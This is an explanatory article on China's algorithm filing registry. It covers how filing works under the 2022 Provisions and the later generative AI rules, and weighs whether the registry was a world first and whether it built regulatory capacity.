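# China's algorithm registry and the claim that it was the world's first algorithm oversight regime

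## What the 2022 rules require and how filing works

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's national internet regulator, keeps a registry of algorithms. Companies that use software to select, rank or recommend what people see online must file details of it with the CAC if their service can sway public opinion or move people to act. The CAC then publishes a short entry for each filing it accepts. This requirement took effect on 1 March 2022 under the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services (the Provisions). Commentators widely called the Provisions a world first, but they disagree more about how useful the filings are. Some think the filings help the regulator learn how algorithms work, while others consider them a formality.

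The Provisions took effect about six months after the first draft. The CAC published the draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, according to *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. It adopted the final text on 16 November. The official version, the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), is dated 31 December 2021 and carries the names of four agency heads: the director of the CAC, the minister of industry and information technology, the minister of public security, and the director of the State Administration for Market Regulation. The CAC's web page, translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022), shows publication on 4 January 2022, which is why some writers date the Provisions to 2021 and others to 2022.

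The 2022 rules are departmental rules. They rank below national laws and the State Council's administrative regulations, but they bind companies within their field, as Pi, Li and Singh explain in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

### What the Provisions regulate

Only a few of the 35 articles deal with filing. Most of the text, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) gives in full, concerns what companies may do with their algorithms. Article 2 covers five types: algorithms that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select, filter search results, or dispatch and make decisions. The last type includes food delivery and ride-hailing software, whose "recommendations" are the jobs it assigns to drivers.

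Content control comes first and recurs through much of the text. Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and give such content prominence on front pages, in hot-search lists and in pop-up windows. They must keep databases to identify unlawful and harmful information, stop unlawful material from spreading and report it to the authorities. Article 14 forbids them to manipulate topic lists or search rankings, or to use algorithms to influence online public opinion or evade supervision. Together, these articles require platforms to steer opinion toward the official line rather than for their own ends.

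The rules give users specific protections. Providers must tell users about the recommendation service and publicise its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms. They must offer either a version that does not target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendation off, and they must let users choose or delete the tags used for recommendations. If an algorithm has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, the provider must explain it. Providers may not push potentially harmful content to minors or use algorithms to lead them into online addiction.

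Article 20 protects the pay and rest of delivery workers and others who take jobs from an app, and requires platforms to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set working time and rewards. Article 21 forbids unreasonable price discrimination based on a consumer's habits. Both problems persist. In January 2026 regulators issued a trial "negative list" of bad algorithm practices on such platforms, and in May the CAC promised more action on unfair pricing, discriminatory order allocation and excessive delivery penalties, as Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reports. The 2021 draft of the rules had also barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final text dropped those words.

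### Filing is not a licence, at least in law

Filing (*beian*, 备案) means placing information on record with an authority. Chinese agencies used the practice long before anyone applied it to algorithms, and the CAC already had a filing system for blockchain services. Legally, a company that files still decides for itself whether to operate, whereas an activity that needs a licence is unlawful unless the authority chooses to grant one.

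The Provisions contain both a permit requirement and a filing requirement. Under Article 13, a company that distributes news through a recommendation algorithm must obtain an internet news permit. For companies that only have to file, Article 25 lets the regulator refuse a filing only if the materials are incomplete. No article lets it reject a complete filing because it objects to the algorithm. Instead, Article 28 lets the CAC and its partner agencies assess and inspect a service and set a deadline for fixing any problems they find.

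Chinese drafters still distinguish between approval, licensing and filing. In July 2026 the CAC published a draft rewrite of the Internet Information Service Management Rules, the State Council regulation on which the Provisions are partly based. The CAC's draft (2026) would require approval (核准) from the telecommunications authorities before anyone offers an internet information service, a licence (许可) for commercial telecommunications business, and filing (备案) for the allocation of internet addresses.

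English-language writers often translate *beian* as "registration". This can confuse readers because China also has *dengji* (登记), a lighter procedure, mostly for record-keeping, that Pi and colleagues distinguish from filing.

The legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on problems with the filing duty, 刘 (2025) argues that this dispute has hindered the system's implementation. 刘 proposes treating filing as an administrative fact, roughly an act that records something without granting or removing a right.

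### The duty, step by step

Article 24 requires a company to file only if its recommendation algorithm service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The Provisions don't define either phrase, and the authorities apply them broadly. Pi and colleagues find that in practice the filing system covers every public-facing AI service.

A company that meets the test fills in an online form with its name, the form of the service, the field of application and the type of algorithm. It attaches the text it proposes to make public and a security self-assessment, which describes the algorithm's risks and safeguards.

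The Chinese text gives a company ten working days to file, counted from the day it starts providing the service, so the rule describes filing after launch. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, takes this as a sign in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the drafters had in mind a simple registration of services already running, not a licence to start one.

Pi and colleagues instead describe the system as pre-market approval and treat operating without a filing number as illegal. For recommendation algorithms, this is hard to reconcile with Article 24, under which the filing period starts once the service is already live. Their description fits the separate large-model filing for generative AI much better, because authorities test those models before the public can use them.

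The national or provincial office of the CAC has 30 working days after receiving the materials to respond. If they are complete, it accepts the filing, issues a number and publishes the entry. If not, it must notify the company and explain why within the same period. Once its filing is accepted, the company must display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

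After that, the company must report any change to the filed information within 10 working days. If it shuts the service down, it must cancel the filing within 20 working days.

Article 27 also requires a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations", and the Provisions leave its procedure to other rules. This assessment is separate from the self-assessment submitted with the form, which falls under a different article.

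A company that fails to file, or to display its filing number, gets a warning or public criticism and an order to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. These penalties apply only where no higher law sets its own. A company that files false material or hides relevant facts loses its filing and, in serious cases, faces the same suspension and fine. A 100,000 yuan fine would matter little to a large platform, but suspension would do real harm because a feed that cannot update is close to useless.

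### An example: a short-video app launches a new feed

Suppose a company that runs a short-video app launches a feed that picks clips based on what each user has watched. The feed falls within the Provisions. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of China's AI rules by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, lists short-video recommendation among the services covered. A feed open to the general public would very probably meet the public-opinion test too.

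From that Monday, the app needs its notice to users, off switch and safeguards for minors, and the company must hold the news permit if the feed carries news. The company has two working weeks to submit the filing form, on which it would enter "personalised recommendation" as the algorithm type. The regulator then has six more working weeks to check that the form is complete. If both take all the time allowed, the feed could run for about eight weeks before the company has a filing number.

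If the app already had a filing, the new feed might count as a change to that filing rather than a new service. Article 24 leaves that open, but the company has ten working days in either case. If it later changes the feed in a way that makes the filed description wrong, it has another ten working days to update the filing. If the company withdraws the service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing.

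Some app stores now ask for a filing number before they list a new app, according to Pi and colleagues. A developer who depends on those stores therefore has to file before launch, even though Article 24 allows filing afterward.

### Deep synthesis and generative AI

The Provisions listed "generative or synthetic" algorithms as one of their five types, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Regulators still wrote separate sets of rules for AI-made media, and each set reused the filing requirement.

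The first set, issued in late 2022 and in force from 10 January 2023, covers software-generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people, which Chinese law calls deep synthesis. Bit Wise found that these rules essentially repeat the filing and assessment requirements of the Provisions, except that they separate the company that offers a service to users from the company that supplies the technology behind it, and require both to file. One firm can fill both roles. Baidu has filed its ERNIE model twice, as a service provider for its consumer app and website and as technical support for products it sells to businesses. The short-video company in the example could also come under these rules if it added an AI dubbing tool.

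Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an early analysis from the same law firm (解 and 赵, 2023). Article 17 requires providers whose services have public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithms, and update or cancel those filings, "in accordance with" the Provisions, so it creates no new procedure. On paper, a chatbot was therefore subject to the same after-launch filing as a video feed, but in practice a stricter filing for large models developed alongside it.

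Measures on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, still require algorithm filing for the services they cover, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They also require a safety assessment report to the provincial regulator before launch, which Article 24 does not require for recommendation algorithms. Draft rules on "digital virtual humans" would require algorithm filing too, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. The consultation ended on 6 May 2026.

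### A new website in November 2026

Although much has been built on them, the Provisions appear to retain their original wording. In April 2026, 解 and colleagues listed them as in force since March 2022 and mentioned no amendment.

The July 2026 draft would expand the regulation above the Provisions from 27 articles to 94 and bring in duties now scattered across many sets of rules, including those on recommendation algorithms, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). A summary from the state broadcaster's news service, *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (央视新闻, 2026), describes clauses on user tags and manipulated rankings that closely follow Articles 10 and 14 of the Provisions, and a security assessment for services with public opinion properties. If adopted, the draft would move those duties from departmental rules to a higher-ranking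 administrative regulation. The CAC took comments on the draft until 2 August 2026.

On 9 November 2026 the CAC closed the original algorithm filing website and the old blockchain site, and opened a single system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, as it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The CAC gave convenience and more standardised filing as its reasons, and the notice does not change who must file or when. Article 24 still directs companies to the "Internet information service algorithm filing system", the name of the closed site. Companies now file through its replacement, at the same web address and with the same deadline of ten working days.

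## Was it a world first?

Writers who called the Provisions a world first meant different things. Some meant that no country had overseen algorithms of any kind before. Others meant the first national rules specifically for recommendation algorithms, the first right to switch recommendations off or edit the tags behind them, or the first compulsory national registry of private companies' algorithms. The broadest claim is wrong because algorithm oversight began decades earlier. The narrower claims are more accurate, but most need more qualification than they usually get.

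### Who called it a first, and of what

The "world first" label predates the final rules. *Beijing's new algorithm laws are a global first* (Barrett, 2021), published in Fortune within a week of the August 2021 draft, quoted Kyle Freeman of the advisory firm Dezan Shira & Associates calling the rules "the first of their kind globally". Freeman thought they went far beyond the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article also reported that the CAC would have to approve algorithms, which is more than the filing procedure involves.

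Huld (2021), in *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, claimed more specifically that this was the first algorithm regulation in the world to require companies to let users view their profiles and remove keywords from them. Huld wrote for China Briefing, which Dezan Shira publishes, so Fortune and China Briefing are not independent sources.

Chinese writers made the claim as the rules took effect, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, has translated two examples. In *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, published in the Chinese outlet Guancha on 2 March 2022, Xiong Jie called the Provisions the first law in the world to put specific constraints on algorithmic recommendation, "to the best of the author's knowledge", and singled out the off switch as a global precedent. A day later the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China,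 published *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary that describes its own Provisions as the first specific legal norm anywhere for recommendation algorithms in internet services.

The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* for November 2021, evidently revised after the rules took effect, called China the first "major jurisdiction" to implement such restrictions. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, made the broadest claim. It described the Provisions as the first attempt by any national regulator to control the abuse of algorithmic decisions, and did not limit this claim to recommendation algorithms.

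The claim that the registry was a world first is more often implied than stated. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), for example, picked out the "mandatory registration system" as a tool other countries could learn from.

Some sources made narrower claims. Sixth Tone's *China's New Algorithm Rules Take Aim at Big Tech Companies* called the rules the first of their kind "in the country", and the law firm Goodwin (2022) said they were among the most fully developed AI regulations in the world. Quartz wrongly called them China's "first rules governing algorithms"; China had regulated some algorithms since 2018.

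### The best case for the claim

Xiong argues that China took ideas others were still discussing and made them binding, which is a better argument than the headline's. European and American researchers had long proposed algorithm audits, ethics reviews and an off switch, but in Xiong's account the large internet companies never adopted them. Europe's Digital Markets Act, which would restrict targeted advertising, was still under negotiation when the Provisions took effect.

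The rules also changed products quickly. TechNode reported that by mid-March 2022 WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Taobao had all added settings that let users turn recommendations off. No earlier instrument had covered news feeds, search rankings, prices and delivery dispatch in one text and also imposed a filing duty. Huld called the rules the most extensive yet written for recommendation algorithms, which is easier to defend than the claim that they were the first.

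### Oversight of algorithms in general

TechNode's article contradicts its own version of the claim. In it, Elena Scaramuzzi of the research firm Cullen International reports that half the economies in a recent survey, including Brazil, the EU, the UK and some US states, already had rules on transparency, explainability and contestability for certain AI-based decisions.

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already gave people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, and its Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that the law authorises. Article 22 applies when a bank's software rejects a loan application without human involvement, but it does not normally apply to a video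 feed. The GDPR therefore disproves the claim that China was the first to regulate algorithms in general, but not the narrower claim that it was the first to regulate recommendation algorithms.

Finance offers a closer parallel. The European Union's *Directive on markets in financial instruments* (2014), known as MiFID II, has subjected private companies' trading algorithms to oversight since January 2018. Article 17 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its home regulator and the trading venue's regulator. The home regulator can then demand a description of the firm's trading strategies, the parameters and limits on its system, its main risk controls and details of its testing. High-frequency traders must also keep time-sequenced records of every order, including cancellations.

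Governments had also regulated their own software. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them and, if asked, to explain the rules it followed. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, requires federal departments to assess the impact of their automated decision systems and publish the results.

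Adding "national" does not rescue the claim, since the French act and the Canadian directive are both national. It is simply false.

### Rules for ranking and recommendation

The claim is much stronger if it covers only recommendation algorithms, but there were earlier rules for these too. The French act of 2016 also required online platforms to give consumers fair and clear information about how they rank content, goods and services. In 2019, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* imposed a similar duty across the EU for the benefit of businesses that depend on platforms. Article 5 requires marketplaces and app stores to set out in their terms the main parameters that determine ranking and why these matter more than others. Search engines must publish a description of their main parameters and keep it current. The regulation has applied since 12 July 2020, according to legalblog.ie's *Online Intermediation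 [EU]*.

A defender of the Chinese claim could fairly reply that the EU regulation is about disclosure. A hotel-booking site may rank hotels more or less as it likes if it explains the main criteria, and Article 5 expressly exempts it from disclosing the algorithm itself. The Provisions also restrict the ranking. A platform may not manipulate its topic lists or build models that lead users into addiction. Xiong's phrase "specific constraints" fits this difference well.

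Germany's State Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, is harder to reconcile with the world-first claim. It covers "media intermediaries", which include social network feeds and search results. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Article 93 requires these services to explain in plain language how their algorithms work and the central criteria by which they select, present and weight content. The treaty also bans services with a strong influence on the visibility of journalistic content from discriminating against it. The draft that Germany sent to the European Commission (2020) has separate sections on non-discrimination and on submitting documents, and AlgorithmWatch's *Germany's new media treaty demands that platforms explain algorithms and stop discriminating* names both the duty to explain and the ban on discrimination in its title. The ban is a specific constraint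 on algorithmic recommendation, and it predates China's by more than a year.

The treaty is an agreement among Germany's federal states rather than a national law. This seems a weak defence of the world-first claim, because the treaty applies throughout the country and AlgorithmWatch likens it to a federal law. The Provisions are not a national law in the strict sense either, but departmental rules.

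The CAC's more careful wording is defensible. The Provisions appear to be the first national instrument written specifically for recommendation algorithms and applied across industries. The German treaty covers feeds and search results among many other rules for broadcasters and other media, and the French act is a general digital law. The claim depends on the words "recommendation" and "specifically". "National" matters less, since the EU regulation also covers more than ranking.

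### The off switch and the profile tags

China had already required something close to an off switch three years earlier. Its legislature adopted the E-Commerce Law on 31 August 2018, and the law took effect on 1 January 2019, according to NPC Observer's *E-Commerce Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 18 requires online sellers that tailor search results to a consumer's interests or habits to also offer options that do not target those traits, according to the English text held by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

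*Is China showing us the way in regulating algorithms?* (2022), from ChinaTalk, a Dutch blog with the same name as the newsletter, calls China the first country to regulate algorithms tightly. But it also cites Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, who had pointed out that a 2019 consumer protection law already required an option to switch off automated services. Creemers's description is broader than Article 18 of the law, which concerns search results for goods and services.

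The Provisions were not the first rules to let people opt out of personalization, even in China. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021, four months before the Provisions. Article 24 of that law requires companies that push information or marketing to people through automated decisions to offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to refuse. Article 17 of the Provisions offers nearly the same choice, but extends it to the recommendation service as a whole. In Europe, Article 21 of the GDPR has let people stop the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling, since 2018.

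The new switch also didn't always give users much of a choice. Xiong, an IT professional, needed some time to find it in several major apps. After Xiong turned off personalised recommendations on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, its "Select" page showed at most three new items a day and kept repeating old ones.

Huld's claim about profile tags is better supported. Earlier laws gave people some control over the data behind a profile. CGTN's *China's first e-commerce law offers consumers more protection* reported that users could ask a company to show, correct or delete their information under the E-Commerce Law, and the GDPR has similar rights. Under Germany's treaty, users should be able to customise rankings on large "media platforms", according to Inside Global Tech, but these platforms are services that bundle channels and other media, and the rule concerns the order of the offerings.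 Article 17 of the Provisions goes further by requiring companies to build a function for choosing or deleting the tags themselves. Huld was probably right, because none of these earlier laws contains that duty.

### The registry

MiFID II is the precedent that most weakens the registry claim, because it made private companies report their use of algorithms to a regulator four years before China did. FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, lists notification procedures at 17 national authorities in the EU. But a trading firm only has to tell the authority that it uses algorithms, and the authority can then ask for details. Article 17 of MiFID II does not create a public list.

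China had its own precedent in the same industry. The People's Bank of China's *Guiding Opinions on Regulating the Asset Management Business of Financial Institutions*, issued jointly with three other agencies on 27 April 2018, include rules for robo-advisers, software that gives investment advice or manages portfolios. Xinhua Silk Road reported at the time that institutions needed a qualification to offer AI-based advice. Article 23 also requires them to report the main parameters of their AI models and the main logic of their asset allocation to the financial regulators. On paper, this is more technical detail than the 2022 filing form requires, but the rules cover only one industry and do not provide for publishing the reported information.

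Public registers of algorithms also existed, but they covered governments' own systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki voluntarily put theirs online in September 2020 to tell residents which algorithms each city used. The UK launched a national scheme for public bodies in November 2021.

In form, China's registry most resembles the registers that national authorities in Europe kept under the 1995 Data Protection Directive. European companies in all industries generally had to notify an authority before processing personal data by computer, and anyone could inspect the authority's register. The entries covered the purpose of the processing, the types of data and who received them, but not how any algorithm worked. The GDPR abolished the general duty to notify because, according to its preamble, the duty was a burden and had not always improved data protection. China's registry looks less novel beside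 these registers, although its subject is different.

| Rule | Adopted | Binding or voluntary | Applies to | Filed with a regulator | Published | Industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Protection Directive, notification duty | 1995 | Binding | Companies and public bodies | Yes, data processing only | Yes | Many |
| MiFID II, Article 17 | 2014 | Binding | Companies | Yes | No | Finance |
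| France's Digital Republic Act | 2016 | Binding | Companies and public bodies | No | Yes, ranking criteria and public bodies' main rules | Many |
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2016 | Binding | Companies and public bodies | No | No | Many |
| China's asset-management guidance | 2018 | Binding in practice | Companies | Yes | No | Finance |
| China's E-Commerce Law, Article 18 | 2018 | Binding | Companies | No | No | Online retail |
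| EU Regulation 2019/1150, Article 5 | 2019 | Binding | Companies | No | Yes, main ranking criteria | Online platforms and search |
| Canada's automated decisions directive | 2019 | Binding on departments | Public bodies | No | Yes, impact assessments | Many |
| Amsterdam and Helsinki registers | 2020 | Voluntary | Public bodies | No | Yes | Many city services |
| Germany's State Media Treaty, Article 93 | 2020 | Binding | Companies | No | Yes, selection criteria | Feeds and search |
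| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | 2021 | Binding | Companies and public bodies | No | No | Many |
| The Provisions | 2021 | Binding | Companies | Yes, if they meet the public-opinion test | Yes, a short entry | Many |

Of the rules in the table, only the Provisions require companies in many industries to file their algorithms with a regulator that then publishes entries. The registry was therefore very probably the first compulsory national one of its kind. In the usual wording of the claim, "private" already excludes the British, Dutch and Finnish registers, so "national" adds little. The wording should also include "public" and "across industries", because without them MiFID II and China's own robo-adviser guidance came first.

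### The Digital Services Act came later

People sometimes cite the EU's Digital Services Act against the Chinese claim, because it regulates recommender systems directly. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of these systems and any options for changing them. Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each system that does not rely on profiling.

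But the EU adopted the act on 19 October 2022, more than seven months after the Provisions took effect. It entered into force that November and began to bind the first very large services in August 2023, while most other platforms had until February 2024. *State media authorities' new FAQs on media intermediary transparency obligations* (Etteldorf, 2023) reports that in October 2023, when the act was still new, German regulators explained how their own transparency rules fitted beside it.

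Xiong and the Milken Institute were both comparing rules in force with bills, and on that basis China was ahead. Europe would have a better case if proposals counted, because the European Commission published its draft of the act in December 2020, eight months before the CAC published its own draft rules. The act does not affect the claim about the registry, because it lets regulators require very large platforms to explain how their recommender systems work but creates no public register of algorithms.

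## Did the registry build regulatory capacity that other states lack?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued that the registry matters more for what officials learn by running it than for what companies write in it. On this view, the registry built regulatory capacity, meaning the practical ability to obtain, understand, check and act on information about algorithms. Chinese regulators probably did gain capacity after 2022, but it is much less clear that the registry was the reason, and by late 2026 it is hard to argue that other states lack such capacity.

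### Sheehan's argument

Sheehan and Du wrote in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022) that before the registry, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". The filings gave officials a rough outline of the country's influential algorithms, which helped them see where they lacked useful information and gave them a base from which to demand more. Sheehan and Du compared this with China's early efforts to control the internet and social media. Officials gradually tightened that control as they came to understand the industry, although outsiders had often called the efforts futile.

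Sheehan (2023) developed the point about reuse a year later in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, arguing that a ministry writing a new rule can easily include the filing duty and adjust what companies must disclose. Sheehan called this "regulatory scaffolding" because it makes later rules easier to build. The argument does not depend on the quality of the early filings, and Sheehan allowed that the information in them "may or may not prove to be useful to regulators". Officials would also discover gaps in their own knowledge when they met companies to discuss the filings, and could fill those gaps by training or hiring.

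*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that regulators had added a separate process for companies that supply deep synthesis technology and had begun to use filing to check generative AI models before release.

The weakest step is the claim that each reuse makes the next rule easier. Regulators took four months to go from public draft to signed text for the Provisions, ten for the deep synthesis rules and three for the generative AI measures. If a ready-made filing system saved much work, the deep synthesis rules should have gone faster than the Provisions. The arrival of ChatGPT is a more obvious reason for the speed in 2023. This is a crude test, since filing takes up only a small part of each text. Sheehan also expected the scaffolding to help with a national AI law, which the State Council said in June 2023 it would start preparing. China's legislature put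 AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

### Does Sheehan say that other states lack this capacity?

The registry mostly did not build regulatory capacity that other states lack. The work from 2022 to 2024 presents it as something other governments could learn from and use for their own purposes, including democratic oversight, but doesn't survey what regulators elsewhere know. Sheehan suggests that the idea may have come partly from abroad, because an expert whom the CAC consulted on the Provisions had pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The idea may also have a Chinese source, since the legal academic Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment found through an advertisement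 on the search engine Baidu.

Sheehan (2026) comes closer to a comparison in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. According to Sheehan, CAC officials had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began talking with companies in 2022, but understood it much better after years of meetings, designing tests and reviewing the results. Sheehan adds that American regulators find such direct experience hard to get, with the exception of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has technically skilled staff and has tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

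A month later, Sheehan (2026) argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China has more practical experience of regulating AI, while the United States has deeper roots in technical safety research and may lead in testing for dangerous capabilities. Sheehan thinks Americans should learn from China's regulatory system without copying it. This is much weaker than the claim that China has a capacity others lack, which comes largely from readers.

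### How large-model filing works

Generative AI is the best test of the scaffolding argument because it has placed the greatest demands on filing so far. Lawyers call the combination of large-model filing and ordinary algorithm filing a dual system, and the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still describes it that way.

Bit Wise reconstructed the procedure from Chinese documents and from April–June 2024 interviews with lawyers who had taken AI companies through it. If the short-video company from the earlier example trained its own chatbot and wanted to offer it to the public, it would normally complete the ordinary algorithm filing first and then the large-model filing. Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether the company starts the second filing itself or waits for the CAC to ask.

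The company then prepares a set of documents:

- a security self-assessment
- the service agreement for the model
- the rules for labelling its training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

It also has to test the chatbot itself. According to Sheehan, the model must answer at least 90 percent of thousands of test questions "correctly". The questions cover sensitive political and social topics, from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination. A Chinese standards body published draft tests in October 2023 that also limited how often a model could refuse to answer. A national standard took effect in 2025, and Pi and colleagues report that it is now the benchmark in practice.

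Next, the company creates test accounts so that the provincial office of the CAC can question the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other organisations. If the officials are not satisfied, the company trains the model further and the officials test it again, for several rounds if necessary. Once they accept the filing, the provincial office announces it, and the CAC later adds it to a national list. Officials seem to stay in contact with the company after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

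A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model has an easier route. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), an article by two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, explains that the company registers the app with the local office of the CAC, but that many businesses wrongly assume the model's filing covers them.

The CAC had accepted large-model filings for 190 services by August 2024. The total reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 988 by 30 June 2026, according to 证券时报's *国家网信办：5月至6月新增120款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*. By then local offices had also registered 598 apps or functions that use filed models.

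The CAC publishes only successful applications, so nobody outside the government knows how many stalled. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. But academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

### Registration or licence?

Bit Wise points out that two scholars read this system in opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported lawyers' observations that many AI companies were now "merely required to register" their security assessments with local offices, instead of obtaining a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

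Bit Wise's interviews partly reconcile Zhang's and Sheehan's accounts. The lawyers described ordinary algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality, which fits Zhang's account. They said large-model filing was much harder, with officials able to keep a product offline until they approve of its answers, which fits Sheehan's. But Zhang was writing about generative AI companies, so this distinction doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Timing may explain some of the rest, since Zhang's lawyers spoke in December 2023, a few months before Bit Wise's, and Bit Wise heard repeatedly that the procedures kept changing and that companies had different experiences.

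Sheehan's description better fits a public chatbot built on a company's own model. The procedure still differs from a normal licence because officials do not formally refuse anyone. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it just adjusts the model and tries again. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the rounds of consultation and testing. A company that gets stuck may be worse off than one refused a licence, because it has no decision to appeal.

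The pre-launch testing in this procedure also seems to owe more to older security assessments than to the registry. In mid-2023 some lawyers called the procedure "security assessment 2.0" because the authorities were falling back on a 2018 assessment for new technologies. Sheehan thinks the registry's own self-assessment probably follows a CAC document, also from 2018, that already used the test of public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities. The 2022 registry added a standing duty to file and gave the CAC a place to start.

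Sheehan's "scaffolding" is easier to see in smaller additions. Pi and colleagues, who adopt the term, show that the CAC now has separate self-assessment templates for different types of algorithm. In 2025 the CAC also added the rules on labelling AI-generated content to the existing filing procedure. In both cases officials added requirements without having to create a new system.

### Have the officials learned?

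The best-known evidence against the CAC's technical expertise comes from a meeting with ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details" of its algorithms, so ByteDance's staff used metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan accepts the story and calls such meetings awkward but probably necessary, since officials have to start somewhere.

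That reply holds only if the officials improved. In June 2026 Sheehan wrote that they had, and that enforcement had become "far more streamlined and reasonable" as a result. Sheehan follows these regulators closely and has interviewed people who advised on the rules, so the judgment deserves some weight, but Sheehan offers no measure of what officials know. Enforcement may also have become smoother because the government wanted its AI industry to grow. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline large-model filing and reduce its cost to companies.

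Officials also had other ways to learn. From 2019 the CAC oversaw an industry committee that collected examples of deepfake software and worked on standards for recommendation algorithms, and Sheehan says this work helped the agency learn about both technologies. The CAC's in-house expertise remained limited, so it relied heavily on academics, think tanks and companies. Regulators may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation. If contractors run some of the model tests, part of the CAC's capacity lies outside the agency. This makes the registry's contribution harder to isolate, though it isn't necessarily a weakness.

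Staffing is a more practical problem. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the filings and was considering limiting full checks to high-risk models. It had relaxed its assessments of data exports that spring, partly because it could not keep up with those either. The number of filed AI services has since grown fivefold, but the totals don't show whether officials have become more efficient or check each model less thoroughly.

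Pi and colleagues think the detailed templates reflect a sophisticated understanding of how algorithms differ, but they could not observe how officials verify what companies submit, or whether the authorities have the capacity to do so. This uncertainty matters most for ordinary filing, where the regulator depends on the company's description. In large-model filing, officials can at least prompt the model themselves.

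But those questions are mainly about content, and everyone interviewed for Bit Wise agreed that content security was the priority. Catching a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about politics is a regulatory skill, but a different one from judging whether a video feed encourages addiction in teenagers or whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Enforcement

Regulators have acted against companies that failed to file. In March 2026, the internet regulator in Wuxi, Jiangsu province, summoned a company that had neither registered its AI application nor carried out the required safety evaluations, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026). In September 2025, the CAC published ten model enforcement cases, including one about the safety assessment for deep synthesis, according to Digital Policy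 Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025). Pi and colleagues found that some app stores have removed non-compliant apps on regulators' instructions.

A national campaign that began in April 2026 made unfiled models one of its first targets. In the first phase, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to 朱 and 吕. That figure covers every kind of violation, so we can't tell from it how many companies had failed to file.

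In these cases, the violation exists only because companies have a duty to file with the registry, and a filing number gives an inspector or an app store something simple to check. But the CAC's power to summon companies, run campaigns and get apps removed comes from its wider authority over the internet. Chinese regulators were punishing platforms over their recommendation feeds years before the registry existed.

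Delivery platforms are a harder test of the registry, because the CAC has had their filings since 2022 and the harm is not mainly about political content. An engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. The manager said this after a 2020 magazine exposé, a public outcry and new rules on workers' rights, but a month before the CAC published its first batch of filings. The comment is therefore better evidence that public pressure and the worker-protection rules changed the platform's priorities than that the registry did.

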